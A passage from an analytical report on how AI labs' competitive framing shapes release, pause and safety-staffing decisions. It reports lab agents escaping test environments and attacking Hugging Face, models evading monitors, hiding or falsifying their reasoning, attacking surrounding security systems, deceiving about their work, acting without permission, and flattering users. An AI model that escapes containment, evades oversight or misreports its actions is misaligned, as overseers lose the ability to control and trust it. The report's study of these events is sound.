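This evidence doesn't settle whether the labs are sincere, partly because it relies on their own accounts of what they gave up by pausing. Sacks's test doesn't settle it either. A lab that cared only about profit would refuse to slow down alone, but a sincere lab might also refuse if it expected a less careful rival to overtake it. A lab could also have mixed motives for supporting a rule that reduces a real danger and hurts smaller competitors. How a lab acts when a safety measure would help its rivals would reveal more about its motives than what its chief executive writes.

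Optimism deserves the same suspicion. Platformer argued that Zuckerberg's proposals, which include faster approval of data centers and fewer restrictions on training data, closely match Meta's commercial interests. The column disclosed that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, so the writer also has a personal interest in the subject.

### Studies that count frames

*Mainframes* (Imbrie, Dunham and colleagues, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined how more than 4,000 English-language articles over seven years framed AI. The number of articles that framed it as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. Counts can also mislead in studies of chief executives. For example, Amodei may mention China more often in 2026 than in 2024 simply because he publishes more.

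No known study has systematically coded lab executives' statements as threats or opportunities. PPC Land made a simple start by counting words in Zuckerberg's manifesto, finding 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising". These counts are a good clue to what Zuckerberg wanted to emphasize, but they can't distinguish threat from opportunity, because "balance of power" could refer to competition with China, a dangerous concentration of power, or a hopeful future where everyone has access to AI.

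A proper study would have at least two people code every public statement each leader made over a fixed period, without knowing what the lab released afterwards. A coder who knew that a lab had later rushed out a model might read urgency into its chief executive's earlier statements.

### What staff hear

Public statements reach investors who want growth, officials who want reassurance, and job applicants who may want to work somewhere responsible. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which he sees as a way to spread good practices. The recruiting benefit also gives Anthropic a reason to talk publicly about safety, regardless of what it tells staff about the next launch.

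Leaders can be blunter with employees than in public. In October 2026, Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman wasn't announcing a plan, but an employee who heard about that possibility might worry more about losing the race than someone who read only his November post about shared limits. Internal "code red" memos about rivals' products also use competitive language that the public usually sees only when someone leaks it.

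Staff also hear from other managers, who may disagree with the chief executive. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed the July letter about two weeks before Zuckerberg warned against slowing releases by even a month. Meta's researchers could reasonably have wondered whom to follow, and a study that coded only Zuckerberg's words would have missed the conflict.

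## What labs released, delayed and withheld

Leaders' words are a weak guide to how much risk a lab will accept, because a chief executive can call for caution one week and approve a launch the next. A lab's release decisions are better evidence, especially when outsiders also know what its leaders said beforehand and the results of safety tests. Such cases are few and unrepresentative, because journalists hear about rushed launches when employees complain but rarely hear about launches that a lab postponed.

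### Google's "code red" and Bard

Google had a chatbot model called LaMDA in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but let very few outsiders use it. In mid-December 2022, according to CNBC, Google's leaders told staff that the company still had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. About a week later, the *New York Times* reported that management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT's threat to the search business. In January 2023 the paper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take and to set up a "green lane" for faster approvals.

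Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg reported that before its launch, Google's chatbot Bard gave employees advice on landing a plane that would have caused a crash, and advice on scuba diving that could have killed someone. Two reviewers recommended against the launch, but Jen Gennai, who ran the review group, changed their assessment, according to Nico Grant and Karen Weise in the *New York Times*. She told the reporters that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks, and that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead. Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and labeled it an experiment.

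On 8 February, before Bard launched, Reuters pointed out a factual error in Google's advertisement for the chatbot, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day.

Google held this kind of technology back for well over a year, then released it within four months of a rival's success. Chatbots hadn't become much safer in those four months, so better safety is a poor explanation for the change. The word "recalibrate" also suggests that Google was choosing to accept more risk, not that it had found the risk to be lower. Prospect theory predicts roughly this shift when a company starts to measure itself against a rival that is ahead.

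But the threat and the "code red" came at the same time, so this case can't show how much the wording added to the threat's effect. Millions of people were also happy to use ChatGPT even though it made things up, which suggested that an embarrassing answer would probably harm Google less than it had feared. Google might have changed its mind for that reason even if it hadn't felt threatened.

### A week of tests for GPT-4o

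OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI's public message was about opportunity, and Altman wrote that the new voice mode "feels like AI from the movies". No internal memo describing Google as a threat seems to have leaked, so the timing of the launch is the main evidence of competitive pressure.

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of a new model for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Some of the difference may be due to better tools,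 since automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks.

OpenAI published its full assessment in August 2024, three months after the launch. It rated the overall risk as medium, a level at which its framework then allowed release. There is therefore no sign that a slower schedule would have stopped the release, but the same would be true after most rushed tests, even if hurrying made a lab miss something important one time in ten.

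The most serious accusation about GPT-4o came in August 2025, when the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had cut testing short to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. The tests under its framework covered dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks rather than this one, so another month of them might not have revealed the risk to vulnerable teenagers.

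A later update to GPT-4o shows that a lab can ignore a worrying sign even when there is no known message about a rival. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the updated model's behavior was slightly off. The automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked the model, so OpenAI released it on 25 April. It flattered people and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to users' approval, rather than to fear of Google.

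### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it outperformed OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. On 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" for ChatGPT, according to the *Wall Street Journal* and The Information. He postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that staff could focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

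Threat-rigidity theory would predict OpenAI's decision to postpone new ventures and concentrate on its main product. The link to the release of GPT-5.2 is weaker. A model like that can't be developed in the ten days between the memo and the release, so the memo could have moved the date but not started the project. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason for the date.

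The *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had rejected requests from some employees for more time to improve the model's performance, so the requests weren't safety warnings. The model also came out before February 2026, when OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The "code red" may well have hurried the lab, but there is no good evidence that it led OpenAI to accept more danger to the public.

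### Rules that depend on rivals

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have written safety rules that depend partly on what rivals do. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its safety framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it weakened its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

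The argument is reasonable for one lab but weaker when several labs rely on it. Suppose a careless lab's release creates a 10% chance of a disaster. Five other labs then relax their safeguards, and each adds one percentage point. Each can fairly say it made little difference, but together they have raised the risk to 15%. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival prevents two labs from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it doesn't prevent a whole group from relaxing their safeguards towards the level of the least careful one.

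No lab appears to have announced an adjustment under one of these clauses. The clauses could still matter, because anyone who proposes an expensive safeguard knows that leaders have a recognized reason to drop it later.

In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It replaced the commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protection, "that could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to promise to stop alone while competitors advanced rapidly.

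Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, warned in the same article that without clear thresholds the danger could increase gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. This resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA. A promise to pause is also most useful when pausing would set a lab back, and competition is the main reason it would. A lab that drops the promise because of competition therefore drops it when it would have made the most difference.

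Anthropic's argument does have some merit. If the most careful lab stops and others don't, it may lose its influence over customers, lawmakers and the rest of the industry without preventing any dangerous models. Whether this happens depends heavily on whether other labs would follow its example. Players in the AI race experiment tended to copy safe moves as well as unsafe ones, but each had only one opponent, while Anthropic has many.

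The competitive threat appears in Anthropic's policy, which makes the policy the closest documented link between a lab's framing and its rules on risk. Anthropic could still have decided on the rules for other reasons and added the threat as a justification afterward.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing. It learned that it was responsible for the attack when it asked to have its credentials revoked and found that someone had already revoked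 them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, is OpenAI's own account of its response. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

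Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The evidence for slowing down was unusually strong, because the agents had already attacked other companies. It also showed that OpenAI had ranked its risks incorrectly. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which left some training and testing with tools unmonitored.

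OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Alerts now go to several teams at once, and if those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to halt the activity. That rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching *Challenger* was unsafe.

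Most of what outsiders know about the pause comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That week mattered to how the attack came about, but it ended before OpenAI decided what to pause.

### Astra, delayed and then released

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an OpenAI model that played no part in the attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

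By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the Critical level. In expert tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI also had encouraging results from tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, tried this in 56% of tests without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

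Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for harmful hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attacker made five such requests, each with an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, at least one would get through about 36% of the time. OpenAI therefore relied on other safeguards as well, such as automated classifiers and human investigation of suspicious accounts.

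OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning, but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios covered the launch under the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the reasoning it writes down before answering, and less likely to put incriminating information there. It also reported that Astra sometimes succeeded in evading OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

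OpenAI released a model that behaved better in tests and was harder to monitor. If a model can hide what it is doing, good behavior in tests is somewhat weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. OpenAI stressed that the monitoring results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it was taking the trend seriously.

It is hard to say how long the delay was, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date before August and outsiders can't compare 3 September with the original plan. But the company used the time to add safeguards, so the delay was more than a public gesture.

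### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access sent a query to a public chatbot through the system that looks up website addresses, which OpenAI had left accessible to it. The incident was far smaller than July's, but it came after the August security improvements, which Kahn concluded had been insufficient. OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and again paused training of its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", meaning that nobody was running them.

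Three days later, OpenAI gave up on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone. But it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead without permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

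Reports differed on whether this was a delay or a cancellation. The Associated Press called it a delay, while Ray (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November and released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, so either way customers waited perhaps a month longer for an upgrade.

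OpenAI also gave up less by shelving GPT-6.1 than it would have by shelving GPT-6, because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI put its effort into later models that it expected to be even more capable. Shelving GPT-6.1 was a real concession to safety, and Zeff called such a decision rare. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI would abandon a flagship model if it had nothing to sell in its place.

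Training resumed in the autumn. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own test environments. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI evidently learned from the September escape, but the findings suggest that the first pause ended before OpenAI knew how many gaps remained.

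### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what was already publicly available had narrowed. ChatGPT's success therefore changed the decision, as it did at Google, although Anthropic had said it worried that a release would speed up everyone else.

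In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and gave it to selected organizations that could use it for defense. In June the company released a safer version. Dianne Penn, a head of product management, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to pause after the July incident. In mid-August it published a 186-page report and said that it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. But by 2 September it had paused some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause came about two weeks after OpenAI announced its own, which looks a bit like the copying of safe moves in the race experiment. However, rogue agents had also given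 Anthropic a reason to pause regardless of what OpenAI did.

These pauses came after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so a lab can evidently still pause without one. But its leaders now decide each time whether the danger justifies a pause, and the people who most want to continue can take part in that discussion.

### Use inside the lab

A model can be dangerous before it is released. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that none of the models behind the Hugging Face attack were intended for public release, and it later deactivated an unnamed one that had played a key role. No decision about a public launch could therefore have prevented the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI found that the safeguards on its public products, which were stronger than those on the system its researchers were using, would have detected the attack as unsafe.

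Whether holding back a release also limits internal use therefore depends on the case:

| Decision | Public release | Use inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Withheld | Continued, for safety research |
| OpenAI's first pause, July–August 2026 | Existing products stayed available | Much training and some research stopped |
| Astra, August 2026 | Delayed | Work that met the new security rules continued |
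| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Existing products stayed available | Use of the most capable models stopped |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Canceled | No separate limit announced |

OpenAI's pauses restricted researchers more than customers, which makes sense given where the attack began. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is harder to judge. Jain told reporters that development had to be safe inside the company and in users' hands, but neither the statement nor the reports explained whether staff could keep using the model once training resumed.

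A lab that withholds a model from customers but keeps using it for research loses some income and may still pull further ahead of its rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that in early September, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Outsiders would see withholding the model as cautious, but it would give rivals little reason to slow down.

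OpenAI has begun to treat internal use as a separate decision. Astra had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, and the system card for GPT-6.2 has a separate section on internal deployment. Without such a test, a lab could talk publicly about delaying a release while the riskier decision to use the model internally went unnoticed.

### Other explanations

Leaders' messages are only one possible reason for these decisions. Money, the law, public incidents, better tests and more dangerous models could also explain them, and several of these factors changed at once in 2026.

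| Explanation | Case it fits well | Case it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Bard, as ChatGPT threatened Google's search income | The July pause, which delayed expensive research |
| Law and political pressure | Astra's delay | Bard, which came before the main AI laws |
| Public incidents | Both of OpenAI's training pauses | Claude in 2022 |
| Better tests | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-4o, with a short test schedule |
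| More dangerous models | Astra's delay | Bard |
| Leaders' framing | Bard | The July pause, which began before leaders' public calls to slow down |

Commercial interest can explain Google's rush and OpenAI's delays equally well, so neither case rules it out. Suppose a one-month pause costs a lab $300 million and another break-in would cost it $3 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. A lab that cared only about profit would pause if doing so lowered the chance of a break-in by more than 10 percentage points.

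The law could explain part of what happened in August, because California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Once OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, ignoring its own requirements might have been illegal as well as embarrassing. OpenAI also told the White House about the delay in advance, while the Trump administration was working out how to evaluate models before release. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 became public the day before AI executives were due to meet the president. Launching a model that ignored its instructions would have been awkward that week, but the timing doesn't establish the reason for the cancellation.

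When testing finds more problems, it is hard to tell whether the models are worse or the tests are better, because a lab knows how a model behaves mainly from the tests. GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 on deception and on staying within its instructions, so a stricter attitude at OpenAI can't fully explain why it failed in September. But it might have behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier in the year. If so, GPT-6.1 could have passed in the spring and failed in September because the standard had risen. Comparing all three models on identical tests would settle this.

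OpenAI began to shut down risky research as soon as it discovered the attack. Altman's public remarks about pacing AI came afterwards, so they can't have caused this first pause, although they may have made the later delays easier to defend. For Bard, the "code red" came about three months before Google overruled its reviewers, so framing could have had an effect. For GPT-6.1, leaders had spent two weeks publicly agreeing on the need to slow down, but the September escape also happened in those two weeks.

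OpenAI's conduct in December 2025 and August 2026 is weak evidence that framing affects risk-taking, because its models became more dangerous between the two dates. In December, Altman warned staff about Google, and the company released a model ten days later. In August, he talked about the danger of OpenAI's own models, and the company slowed down. The chief executive and the main competitors were the same, but over those eight months OpenAI's strongest models had gone from below High in cybersecurity to Critical, and its agents had attacked other companies. Even a leader with no talent for framing would probably have behaved differently in August.

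GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 differ in fewer of these ways. OpenAI released GPT-6 and canceled GPT-6.1 within four weeks, both after the Hugging Face attack and under the same framework and much the same laws. But GPT-6.1 had worse test results, a second escape had just embarrassed the company, and OpenAI had less to lose by canceling an upgrade than a flagship. Just after the GPT-6 launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's leaders were already warning about the danger when they released GPT-6, so the warnings alone can't explain why they canceled GPT-6.1.

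A comparison between labs might work better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all dealt with rogue agents in the summer of 2026, but Altman talked about a safety threat while Zuckerberg promoted optimism. A researcher could compare how long each lab stopped training after its incident, which work it stopped, and whether it changed its next release. The incidents differed in severity, and three labs are too few for a statistical test, but the incidents happened within a few months of one another. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, which would require records of internal use that the labs mostly keep private.

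## Whether warnings and safety staff change decisions inside the labs

Outsiders rarely learn who argued for or against a release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public learned that the model had fallen short in tests, but not whether anyone at the company had pushed to release it anyway. Outsiders depend on four kinds of evidence to judge how much influence safety staff have.

Company documents are the easiest to check, though a policy shows only what a lab promised. Named accounts come from people who risk their reputations by speaking, but many of them have a grievance or a new employer. Anonymous accounts can come from people who still work at the lab, but readers can't judge their motives. A survey could show how common an experience is, but nobody seems to have published one asking a representative sample of lab staff whether their warnings made a difference.

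Without such a survey, failed warnings will probably look more common than they are. Suppose staff raise 100 serious concerns in a year and leaders act on 80 of them. If 5% of those 80 warnings become public, along with 50% of the other 20, outsiders hear about 4 successes and 10 failures and conclude that leaders ignore most warnings.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which had four years to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over those four years.

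The promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered only the computing power OpenAI already had in 2023. If that was 100 units and the company later had 1,000, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the total. OpenAI also didn't specify how much the team would get each year.

In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise. About half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team said that leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although the team never came close to using the promised 20%.

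Leike's on-the-record account supports the same conclusion. When he resigned that month, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups.

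Leike knew what his team had requested and received, although he joined Anthropic, a competitor, soon afterwards. Together, the two accounts make a good case that OpenAI did not give the team resources it had promised. They are much weaker evidence about deployment decisions, since neither identifies a release that the team tried to stop. Leike also blamed products rather than fear of a rival, which fits an opportunity frame slightly better than a competitive threat frame. But he wrote four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o just ahead of Google's conference, so he may have had both products and competition in mind.

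OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff several times since then. In October 2024 it split up a team that advised on its readiness for very capable AI. The disputed breakup of the preparedness team followed in July 2026. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on self-improving AI after about five months in the job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. At the time, Altman was telling staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

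Moving safety staff into other teams could bring them closer to the decisions, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to object. Counting safety teams is therefore a poor way to measure influence, and it would be much more useful to count how often a team asked for something and got it.

### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. In an interview with Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors but feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help justify pushing ahead.

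That is the closest any named insider has come on record to describing how a competitive threat frame works at a lab. But it is one person's impression after four months in the job, and he didn't connect it to any particular decision. He gave up money to speak, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept his OpenAI shares.

Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to a pseudonymous personal blog (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). Within two days, US lawmakers were calling for new rules (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). Two days after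 that, Amodei published his case for slowing down (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). The resignation may have led him to publish it sooner, but the Hugging Face incident had already given him a reason to write it.

Unlike the *Challenger* engineers' objection, Coxon's warning reached the top. The chief executive accepted most of it and kept building, though he wanted the industry to go more slowly. Better channels for raising concerns wouldn't have settled the matter, because the two disagreed about what to do and hardly at all about the facts.

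### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Wang was a program manager who had co-led work on safety cases. A week later, the three wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and each described in posts the reason they had heard for their dismissal.

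| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the person | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, told to him verbally and without details | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared company secrets |
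| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accidental click within minutes |

OpenAI hasn't published the specifics of the alleged misconduct. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling of information, in NPR's paraphrase, "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that the work with the evaluator was part of the complaint. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI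 risks*, 2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right if the three did break a rule but OpenAI enforces it more strictly against people who talk to safety organizations. To check that, someone would have to compare how OpenAI treated the three with how it treated employees who shared similar information for other reasons, such as recruiting or sales.

The effect on the remaining staff depends mainly on what they believe. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to sudden dismissal, employees have to guess what is allowed. People who are guessing will probably be overcautious and avoid conversations that OpenAI would have been happy for them to have. The three say their former colleagues are afraid, but they don't say how many, and no current employee seems to have confirmed it under their own name.

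Their letter is also good evidence that leaders had been hearing warnings. They wrote that until that week, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. Balesni had been coordinating his work on keeping models monitorable with executives and board members. According to NPR, an unnamed research leader told staff after the dismissals that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and doesn't fire people for raising concerns.

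The researchers' most specific fear was that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to end or restrict its work with METR. That doesn't seem to have happened, since METR was among the four organizations that began assessments from inside the company in November. The researchers' letter may have helped by making it more embarrassing for OpenAI to pull back, or OpenAI may have intended to continue the work all along.

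OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, over alleged leaks. The Information wrote that it wasn't clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He had also warned the board about weak security, but OpenAI denied that this was why it fired him. Two disputes in three years show that OpenAI's rules on talking to outsiders remained unclear or contested, though they don't prove retaliation.

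### What sources told Axios

The broadest anonymous evidence comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said unreleased models had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

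Researchers and employees also told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Employees at more than one company felt executives did not appreciate how severe the risks were.

"More than two dozen" is limited evidence of how many employees feared that profits would take priority. It counts the sources for the whole article, some of whom may not be employees, and Mills didn't report how many of them had this fear. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them, 25 would be a quarter of 1%. The sources may well have been right about the mood, but they were willing to talk to a reporter, so their views may not be typical.

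The fear about profits concerns a decision executives haven't made yet. None of the sources described leaders overruling safety staff who objected to a release. The report is therefore weak evidence that warnings fail, though it is strong evidence of alarm and open argument.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a fair objection to reserving the strongest models for staff, since the models behind the Hugging Face attack were also internal.

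The report's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. This could weaken safety staff whatever their leaders want, because a team that can no longer read a model's reasoning has less evidence to present. If the team also has to prove that the model is dangerous, it will lose more arguments even if the danger is growing.

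### Surveys and the other labs

The nearest thing to a survey of lab staff is a set of interviews for a report that the US government commissioned. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes one of the report's co-authors as saying that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". But the researchers didn't interview a random sample, so we can't calculate what share of staff were worried.

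Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI signers of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which supports tools for slowing AI development. That is too many people to dismiss as a few malcontents, but signing doesn't show whether someone had ever raised a concern at work. Boeing's 2016 survey about undue pressure came much closer to measuring that. A lab could survey its staff anonymously about whether they had raised a safety concern in the past year, whether anyone had answered, and whether the decision had changed. It could then publish the results voluntarily.

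Evidence from the other labs is thin. At Google DeepMind, nearly 200 employees signed an internal letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations. In August, TIME reported that four anonymous employees said leaders hadn't given a meaningful response.

The best evidence from Meta is a leaked document of internal rules, which Reuters revealed in August 2025. The rules allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, so giving these reviewers more power might not have helped.

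The evidence about xAI comes mainly from anonymous accounts. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was a "dead org" there. One remark can't establish that, but xAI's published policy gives a more favorable impression, and the contrast is a reason not to rely on policies alone.

### What the risk culture scores measure

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. They scored each against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture.

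For that last figure, the researchers rated only what companies had written, not how people behaved at work, so a lab with excellent habits and a short policy document would score badly. A company earned points on this criterion if its framework contained commitments to build awareness of risk into daily work, through training, drills or interviews with engineers. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%. xAI got 50%, partly for a statement that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

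The researchers scored commitments on whistleblowers separately. Anthropic received 90% for promising an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the executive who runs the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate.

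Two of the governance scores relate more directly to influence. The second column below gives the score for whether anyone has a defined role in challenging management.

| Lab | Risk governance overall | Challenge to management |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 25% |
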